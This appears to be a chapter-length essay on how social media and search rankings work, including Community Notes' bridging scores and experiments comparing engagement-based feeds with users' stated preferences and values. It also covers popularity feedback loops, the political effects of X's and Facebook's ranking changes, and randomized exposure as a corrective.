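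Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without being told who is on the left or the right. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful rating as 0, then looks for the viewpoint and quality values that best reproduce the ratings. Raters who tend to disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. A film recommender built on the same mathematics would use the viewpoint term to find what each person likes. Community Notes sets that term aside and publishes a note if its quality, the part of its approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, is at least 0.40.

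Take two notes that 18 out of 20 raters found helpful. The overall mean is 0.4, every rater has a leniency of 0, and viewpoints are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The first note had 18 raters on the left, who all approved, and two on the right, who both rejected it. A quality of 0.1 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 reproduce those ratings exactly:

left: 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

right: 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

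The second note had ten raters on each side, and nine of each ten approved. Viewpoint explains nothing here, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its quality has to account for the whole gap between 0.4 and 0.9:

either side: 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.9

Both notes have 90% approval, but the first note's quality is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favourable, would have published both.

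The real system is more cautious. It penalizes high values of note quality more heavily than high values of viewpoint, so it attributes approval to shared politics rather than note quality where possible. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty now works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With its 20 ratings, the second note would score only about 0.34, and it would need 36 ratings of the same kind to be published. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other check, 34% would be published if they got more ratings like those they already had. This caution keeps bad notes out, but it also delays useful corrections, which do little good once a post has spread.

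Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes on representative samples of its users. In April 2022, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the notes helpful. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. This is good evidence that bridging can select corrections that people on both sides will use. Choosing posts for a feed is harder, and researchers have tested that separately.

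Ratings of helpfulness also don't measure importance, since a note can be a good correction to a trivial post. Tournesol, a non-profit project, shows volunteers two YouTube videos at a time and asks which one should be recommended more widely. Volunteers can also compare the videos on further criteria, including reliability, clarity and importance. The system turns these comparisons into scores, much as a reward model does, and limits how far any one volunteer can shift the result. It is one of the few recommenders that collects judgements of importance from the public instead of inferring them. But the people who volunteer to compare videos about vaccines or climate change are hardly representative of YouTube's viewers.

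### The objections

Critics see this view as paternalistic, and they have a principled reason in the liberal model, which leaves citizens to decide what they need to know. Part of the answer is that paternalism means overriding a person's choice for her own good, while a notice about lead in the water belongs in her feed mainly for the sake of her neighbours and their children. That justifies a limited claim on her attention. It is fair to ask her to look at the warning, but much less fair to ask her to give up football news for balanced coverage of a tax bill. Helberger mentions a compromise that a liberal could accept, in which the general part of a news site carries what everyone should know and the recommender serves personal interests.

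Capture is a more serious danger, because someone controls a setting in every method described here. A government that wanted less reporting on corruption could use NAILS just as effectively by lowering the target for it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues let each media organization choose between models of democracy, so an owner can pick whichever suits them.

Bridging is harder to capture because its verdicts come from thousands of raters, but it can favour conformists. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, the system first gave notes provisional labels, then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. The tests excluded careless and malicious raters, but also anyone who was often right when most others were wrong.

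A feed that rewards agreement may also be bland. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theory and neglects agonism, the view that conflict is a permanent and healthy part of politics. A call to abolish slavery would have won very little support across political divides in the United States of 1850. Bridging suits factual corrections much better than political demands, because a correction that pleases only one side is probably flawed, while political demands often begin on one side. Lazar asks only that people tolerate and trust each other enough to talk and to accept a joint decision, a standard that a heated argument can meet.

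Both sides can also agree on something false. If left and right both blame a neighbouring country for a war that their own army started, a note repeating the claim will get a high quality score. The Birdwatch survey might not have caught this, because it counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the tweet, which a persuasive falsehood could also do. Bridging filters out partisan errors, but errors that everyone shares need another check, such as experts or evidence.

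The same arithmetic can give a low score to a note about a minority's urgent concern. For example, a note might point out that a televised flood warning had no captions. Fifty people on the left and fifty on the right rate it, and five in each group are deaf. Only those ten find it helpful, so approval is 10% on both sides. With an overall mean of 0.4, the note's quality is about −0.3, well below the −0.08 at which Community Notes labels a note unhelpful. The system treats this as agreement across the divide because it represents only the divide between left and right. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single viewpoint dimension to avoid overfitting, in which a model mistakes chance patterns in the ratings for real ones. A second dimension could capture the disagreement between deaf and hearing raters, but the note would still need approval from hearing people to be published.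 The critical model would rank the note near the top if someone had already decided that deaf people's concerns deserve priority.

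## Does attention track what people value?

People who rank by engagement accept that a single click is weak evidence of what someone values. A user may tap a post by accident, or miss one she would have loved because she was interrupted. Across millions of taps, random errors like these mostly cancel out. Critics' arguments therefore depend on a systematic gap, in which some kinds of post reliably get more attention than people think they deserve. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this bias.

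Defenders of engagement-based ranking must assume that behaviour is good evidence of what people value, so that posts with higher predicted engagement are generally the ones people would be glad to have seen. Some make the stronger claim that a person values whatever she chooses, by definition. No experiment could refute that, but the weaker claim could be false.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect a systematic gap between what people attend to and what they value. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions best.

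### Two selves with one account

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone takes the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it with less worry.

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and whenever an item hooks it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four quantities:

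- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user gains nothing from further items but keeps going for as long as they hook the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

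session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If v is 3 and W is 1, changes to the content have these effects:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Hooks the impulsive self half the time | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hooks it four times out of five | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

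In the second and third rows, sessions grow from two items to three, but the user gains in one case and loses in the other. A platform that records only session length can't tell the two cases apart. If p rises above 0.8, the benefit turns negative, so the reflective self stops opening the app and session length falls from six to zero. A platform that raises p to get the longest possible sessions will therefore end up at the point where the user gains nothing, even though the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy.

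Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, in their model, maximizing engagement is nearly ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Moreish content can be better for users, up to a point, if it is also more valuable to the reflective self. Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse, for instance if a long series of instructional videos keeps people busy when one short video would have been enough.

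Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which a defender of engagement may dispute. The model can't show how moreish any actual feed is, but it does suggest what a platform could measure. Retention helps only a little, since a user whose benefit has fallen from 4 to 0.5 will still come back. A better sign of moreish content is that visits get longer while fewer people visit, because those with better things to do leave first. The platform could also ask people how much they had meant to watch. In the last row of the table, the user wanted two items and saw six. Another option is to insert a break into the feed. This would make little difference to people who still wanted more but would let the others go, so if many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish.

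### What people want to read and what they wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the conflict directly. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained one model on each kind of answer. Then 6,488 new people reacted to 42 posts, and each was recommended one of ten other articles. Depending on their group, they got the article the first model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the second model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

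The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Of those offered the "actual" choice, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" choice. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. On a seven-point scale, readers of the "actual" choice enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52), but readers of the "ideal" choice felt better off for having read it (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time better spent (4.26 against 3.87). Readers of the "ideal" choice were also slightly more inclined to use the service again.

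The critics' argument depends on a systematic gap like this one. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. But both models beat random choice on every measure, including how much better off people felt, so what people actually want is still decent evidence of what does them good. Enjoyment also has value, and readers given the "ideal" recommendations enjoyed their reading less. The experiment covered only one article in one session. Khambatta and colleagues also trained both models on what people said, so even the "actual" preferences were self-reported.

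Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb had marked as a match, only 48.3% matched according to the users. Meta's other figures imply that about 39% of all the rated videos matched, so the rules did only a little better than picking at random. The task was hard, though, because the ranking system had already chosen every video people saw.

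A model trained on the survey answers raised the figure to 63.2%. It relies partly on the main system's predictions of what users will do, so behaviour can reveal a good deal about stated interest when surveys are used to interpret it. In a test with more than ten million users, adding the new model to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. This result is a problem for both sides, because there was a gap between behaviour and stated interest, but narrowing it increased engagement. The surveys also measured interest, which is a weaker standard than value. The man who has given up drinking could truthfully answer that a whisky review matches his interests.

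### What Twitter's algorithm added to people's feeds

The best evidence from a real feed comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. Since everyone rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

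Comparing the algorithm's choices with a chronological feed accounts for whom people follow, but not for which of those accounts they want to see more of. Someone who follows a calm account and an angry one might want more from the angry one. So the researchers also asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers about the chronological tweets varied.

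| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
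| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the service with the algorithm's feed than with a chronological one. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Attention and stated preference therefore conflicted for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole.

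Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm increased all four of the emotions they measured in readers: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feeds should bring people back.

The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

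That finding fits poorly with the idea that an impulsive self craves hostility and a reflective self rejects it. On reflection, people seem to have disliked hostility mainly when it was aimed at them. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile one first, a rule users hadn't asked for, hostility towards the other side fell sharply without the feed filling up with views users agreed with.

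The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. A platform could draw on a much larger pool. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### Values on X, and the part replies play

Unlike Milli and colleagues, who asked people about particular tweets, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked what people valued in life (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, chosen to be nationally representative, and measured how much each cared about Schwartz's 19 values. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model rated which values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated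 how much expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in "For You".

Researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.302, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. This correlation did not differ between the parties. For the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the average correlation was −0.150.

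| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A second study found correlations of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. This supports the difference between the parties but not the claim that the algorithm works against Republicans' values. All these correlations are small. The negative ones describe which posts the algorithm favoured, so a "For You" feed could still consist mostly of posts that match the user's values.

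The rows on likes and reposts support the defenders, since people mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is therefore too strong. Only replies departed from this pattern, and only Democrats' replies went against their values on average. Epstein and colleagues propose that people reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest and shows more such posts, which draw more replies.

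Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight. A small, unusual part of people's behaviour could therefore have determined much of what they saw.

The direct evidence is thin. The researchers had value ratings for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so the figures for replies seem to rest on about 65 replies. The difference between the parties also has another possible explanation. The algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and held back posts expressing care for others. If Republicans rank the first group of values higher than Democrats do, the gap would appear regardless of what people replied to. Epstein and colleagues accept that their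 mechanism still needs a causal test.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirming that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", or posts designed to make them angry. Bier said X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data or definition of ragebait, but he had little reason to invent the admission.

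### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Cunningham observed that users, when asked, are often fairly positive about content that contains abuse or hyper-partisan politics. In those cases, users' attention matches their stated preferences, and the disagreement is between users and critics of the content. Critics can still object to its effects on other people, but they can't argue that users don't really want it.

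Industry experience varies, however. According to Milli and colleagues, the experts at the workshop on non-engagement signals agreed that survey answers usually correlate with measures of harmful content, and that using them in ranking can improve retention. The results probably depend a lot on the question. Someone who believes a false story is likely to answer yes to "Was this informative?", but the answer to "do you want to see tweets like this?" does not depend on belief in the same way.

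People may also describe an idealized self in a questionnaire, as they may when setting sliders for a feed. This is a greater problem for Epstein and colleagues, who asked about life in general, than for Milli and colleagues, who asked about the tweets themselves.

The best objection is that people may reply to a post because it conflicts with their values. Suppose a councillor posts a joke about homeless people, and a woman who volunteers at a shelter writes a long answer. The study rates the values in the councillor's post, so it counts her reply as engagement that goes against her values. She may be glad she had the chance to answer, or she may feel that the exchange ruined her evening. Her reply and her questionnaire answers would be the same either way, so they can't show which she felt.

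### An experiment that would decide the matter

Finding out whether people value what holds their attention would require asking them, preferably a few days later. A platform could randomly assign volunteers to one of two feeds for several months, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other by predictions of how glad they would be, looking back, to have seen each post. Both feeds would draw on the same pool of posts, and nobody would know which feed they had. Each week the platform would ask people about a few posts from several days before, including whether they were glad to have replied to the ones they answered. Outside researchers should fix the wording in advance so that the company couldn't choose the question that suited it. A random half of each group would get a feed that ignored predicted replies, to test the mechanism Epstein and colleagues propose.

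The groups would then swap feeds. After using both, each person would choose one to keep for the next three months, with no switching back. Defenders of engagement would have to take that choice seriously because it is behaviour. Critics would have to take it seriously too, because people would make it calmly, with no post in front of them.

If the critics are right, the engagement feed will produce longer sessions but less satisfaction a few days later, and most people will give it up. If the defenders are right, people will be just as satisfied with what it showed them and will keep it. The answer may well differ by subject, as it did on Twitter, so predicted engagement could be a good way to rank recipes and a bad way to rank politics. People might also rate the posts in the second feed more highly and still choose the engagement feed, which would be good evidence that they rated posts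 as the people they would like to be.

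## Does ranking measure importance or produce it?

Asking people whether they value what held their attention assumes that their values did not come from the feed. Suppose two equally good pages about bee deaths are at ranks 1 and 2, and one in five people who look at either listing clicks on it. On the attention curve used earlier, the second listing gets 63% as much attention as the first, so a thousand searches bring the first page 200 clicks and the second 126. A search engine that ranks by clicks will keep the first page on top, though readers like both equally.

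Engineers can correct for this by dividing each page's clicks by the attention its position gets, which gives 200 for both. But this doesn't correct for people clicking on things because others did, months of reading changing what they like, or website owners rewriting their pages to suit the ranking. In those cases a high rank is partly a result of earlier ranks, so it is weaker evidence of anything else.

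Every view of importance relies on human choices that earlier rankings helped shape. Authors link to pages they found through a search engine, and recommenders learn from choices people made among earlier recommendations. Paid raters, editors and users who adjust their own ranking settings have all spent years reading ranked pages.

### Self-reinforcing popularity

Measuring how much of a song's success comes from its early success would require running history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many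 earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts.

In the first of two experiments, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement, so downloads couldn't move a song up the page. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently. In the second experiment, the worlds listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded on top. Inequality rose further, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

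Visitors were randomly assigned to worlds, so this is causal evidence that seeing other people's choices changes what becomes popular. The second experiment changed both the layout and the order of the songs, so the extra inequality could come from the songs' positions or from the counts being easier to compare. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people also see advertising and talk to each other.

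A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity before showing it to 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

People who rank by engagement can accept these results. Quality in Music Lab is itself a count of downloads, so the experiments suggest that choices are good evidence when people make them independently. However, hardly anyone on a large platform chooses independently.

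### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Researchers can't rerun the web to compare outcomes, so they have had to study search engines using models and observation. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. This doesn't show that search engines were responsible, because people who only follow links also come across well-linked pages more often.

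Cho and Roy compared two imaginary webs. In one, people discovered pages only by following links, and in the other, only through a search engine that listed popular pages first. A new page took 60 times longer to become popular in the web with the search engine.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, checked this kind of model against real traffic. They wrote the relationship as

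traffic to a page ∝ (number of links to it)^γ

If people only follow links, γ is 1. If they only search, γ is larger. Fortunato and colleagues estimated that clicks are proportional to rank^−1.6 and that a page's rank number is proportional to links^−1.1, which together give a γ of about 1.8. They then looked up the links and traffic of 28,164 sites, using Yahoo and a browser toolbar that recorded which sites people visited.

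| | γ | Traffic to a page with ten times the links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times as much |
| People only search, Cho and Roy's figures | 2.25 | 178 times |
| People only search, Fortunato and colleagues' figures | 1.8 | 63 times |
| Actual traffic, over part of the range | 0.8 | 6 times |

Actual traffic was less concentrated than in either imaginary web. Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to the variety of people's queries. A query like "why do my bees die in late winter" matches relatively few pages, so a hobbyist's page competes only with those, not with the most popular sites on the web. When the researchers included in their model the number of pages that real queries match, it closely reproduced the traffic data. In *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy*, a Google Research paper, McCurley also concluded that search engines spread attention more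 evenly than ordinary surfing does.

This is good evidence against the fear that search engines would send everyone to the same few sites, but weaker evidence on whether a particular rank is deserved. The study compares sites at one moment and doesn't track how long new pages take to find readers. Among the pages that match the beekeeper's query, the oldest may still come first because people keep finding it there and linking to it. Fortunato and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their data. People may see less need to link to sites that anyone can find by searching.

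A social feed has no search query to limit which posts compete, though personalization partly does this. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* models the loop between what users do and what a feed shows them. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

### Changes in the audience

Popularity can reinforce itself even if everyone's tastes stay the same, but a feed may also change those tastes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this with 4,965 active American X users in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. For each starting feed, the table gives the difference, in percentage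 points, between people assigned to switch and people assigned to stay.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finding the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
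| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

The second row directly measures what people consider important. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved issues such as inflation, immigration and crime up their lists. The algorithm also changed what they read. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one, and posts from news organizations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

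Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, if they had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what the algorithm may have introduced them to.

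The researchers assigned feeds at random, so the effect of switching the algorithm on is causal. The claim that this effect lasts is an inference, because they didn't switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. The two columns also describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed might react to any feed differently from those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the contrast, but the groups may differ in other ways. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

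The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi points out that ranking by engagement could favour other politics in a country where different posts draw the most reactions.

These results complicate the evidence on whether attention tracks what people value. Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues both compared the algorithm's choices with posts from accounts that people follow. If earlier rankings helped determine whom people follow, the algorithm also influenced that baseline, and the comparison may understate its effect. Stated preferences have a similar weakness. A woman who turns up the slider for news about crime may do so because her feed has shown her a lot of crime. Her concern may still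 be justified, since people also learn about real problems from feeds, but her setting isn't independent evidence that the feed was right to show her crime.

### Changes in what people produce

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as a feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

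Facebook's internal point system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30. A recipe post with 1,000 likes and ten significant comments would earn 1,300 points, while a quarrel with 100 likes and 100 significant comments would earn 3,100. Introducing the system slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

Publishers noticed what the new formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that one of BuzzFeed's big successes was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. One Polish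 party's social media team estimated that it had gone from making half its posts negative to making 80% negative, explicitly because of the change.

These accounts come from people with reasons to complain, and outside data support only part of them. The analytics firm Sotrender analyzed Polish parties' posts, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts became more likely to attract many shares, so the incentive seems to have been real. But the main opposition party had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

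Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That could be true even if publishers and parties adapted to the change. The company also lowered the value of an angry reaction in steps, to zero by October 2020.

Studies of the wider effects disagree. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. They found no measurable effect of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, but their data end in March 2018 and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 19%. In December 2017, Facebook had demoted posts that beg for likes and shares. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14% after that change, though this estimate is only weakly significant. There is some evidence that sites with better search engine optimization recovered sooner, which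 suggests that skill at adapting to algorithms affects who gets read.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. After the 2018 change, politics made up a larger proportion of these posts, because there were fewer non-political posts and no more political ones. This is consistent with owners of cookery and hobby pages giving up when fewer people saw their posts, but other things changed in those years too. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. They say only that the algorithm may have been the cause.

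Producers don't always follow the ranking. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to news on Facebook fell in those years, but the supply of news did not. A newspaper that writes its articles for its own site loses little by posting them on Facebook as well.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (November 2026) generalizes from such cases. Clementson argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, and people who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. In this "selection environment", as Clementson calls it, the supply can change even if nobody alters their style, because people whose posts already suit the ranking formula gain a larger audience while others give up. Poland's far-right Confederation party, formed in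 late 2018, might be an example. The head of its social media team said "we are good with emotional messages", and by 2021 it had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party despite holding only 11 seats in parliament. But its supporters were also younger than most parties', which could explain much of its success online.

Clementson's article is a commentary, and most feed experiments could not detect the effect it describes. Gauthier and colleagues compared people on two feeds, but both feeds drew on posts by the same writers. If the algorithm had made all those writers angrier, both groups would have read angrier posts, and the comparison would not have shown the change.

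Link spam is the clearest case of ranking changing what people publish, since people create such links only because search engines count them. Writers have a similar incentive to suit AI search engines. Any website owner can write short passages that give the answer near the start, which retrievers favoured in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests. It is less clear whether doing so earns more citations, since Chen and Koudas found that a page's place in the underlying search results mattered far more for citations than its own features. A company that wants an AI assistant to cite it may do better to raise its search ranking, including by the old method of buying links.

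### What randomized exposure can restore

A ranking system that sometimes shows items in random places can learn how people respond to them regardless of their earlier rank. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed this for search engines. The method leaves the first few results in place, then fills each later position with either the next most popular page or, with a fixed probability, a page from a shuffled pool of new ones. If only the top result stays in place and the probability of choosing a new page is 10%, the first ten results will include about one new page.

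They tried a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. For about half the volunteers, the site inserted new jokes just below rank 20 instead of leaving them to earn a place. The share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60% higher in this group. But jokes are an easy case because people can judge them immediately.

Random placement also usually replaces a better page with a worse new one, and it takes many showings to find the exceptions. Suppose 15% of people click on a new page and 10% click on an established one. With 200 random showings of each, a gap of that size could be luck, but with 2,000 it almost certainly isn't. A large feed can collect 2,000 showings quickly. The beekeeper's query may not come up that often in a year, so random placement helps least with the obscure pages that need it most.

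Randomizing the order of items leaves other influences in place. In Music Lab's first experiment the songs were in random positions, but showing download counts still made success more unequal. A platform that wanted independent judgements would also have to hide like and share counts. Even then it would be measuring the tastes of people who have used ranked feeds for years. Pandey and colleagues argued similarly that even the owner of the most popular search engine couldn't run a clean experiment on the web, because its earlier rankings would have had lasting effects on links and visits.

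Random placement doesn't show how ranking affects what people write, because a headline written to attract clicks will attract them in any position. To measure that effect, a platform would have to apply different ranking formulas to different groups of people who post. Facebook came close to this in 2020, when it changed how it ranked political and health information. It had been boosting posts that it expected people to comment on or share as they passed from user to user, and it reduced this boost for those topics. Hagey and Horwitz report that it was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. If Facebook had chosen the countries at random and recorded what their publishers and political parties posted over the next year or two, it could have found out how much of the anger in its feeds came from its own formula.

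## What happens when the ranking target is changed?

Facebook changed its ranking formula for everyone in 2018, so outsiders had no unaffected group of users for comparison. Researchers have since run experiments that change the ranking for some randomly chosen users but not for others. The results give an idea of what a platform would lose, and its users would gain, from a different ranking target.

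### What a chronological feed rewards

The oldest alternative to ranking by engagement is the chronological feed. It still ranks posts, by the time they went up. This treats the newest post as the most important and gives an account exposure in proportion to how often it posts, though many people call the feed neutral because the company doesn't have to predict or score anything.

Suppose a woman follows 50 friends who each post once a week and five shops that each post ten times a day. Her friends together write about seven posts a day and the shops write 50, so the shops fill seven-eighths of her feed. If posts arrive evenly and she reads the newest 20 at breakfast, they cover only a little over eight hours, and she misses the pregnancy a friend announced the previous afternoon. A designer could limit each account to one post a day, but that would mean deciding that every account deserves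 equal space.

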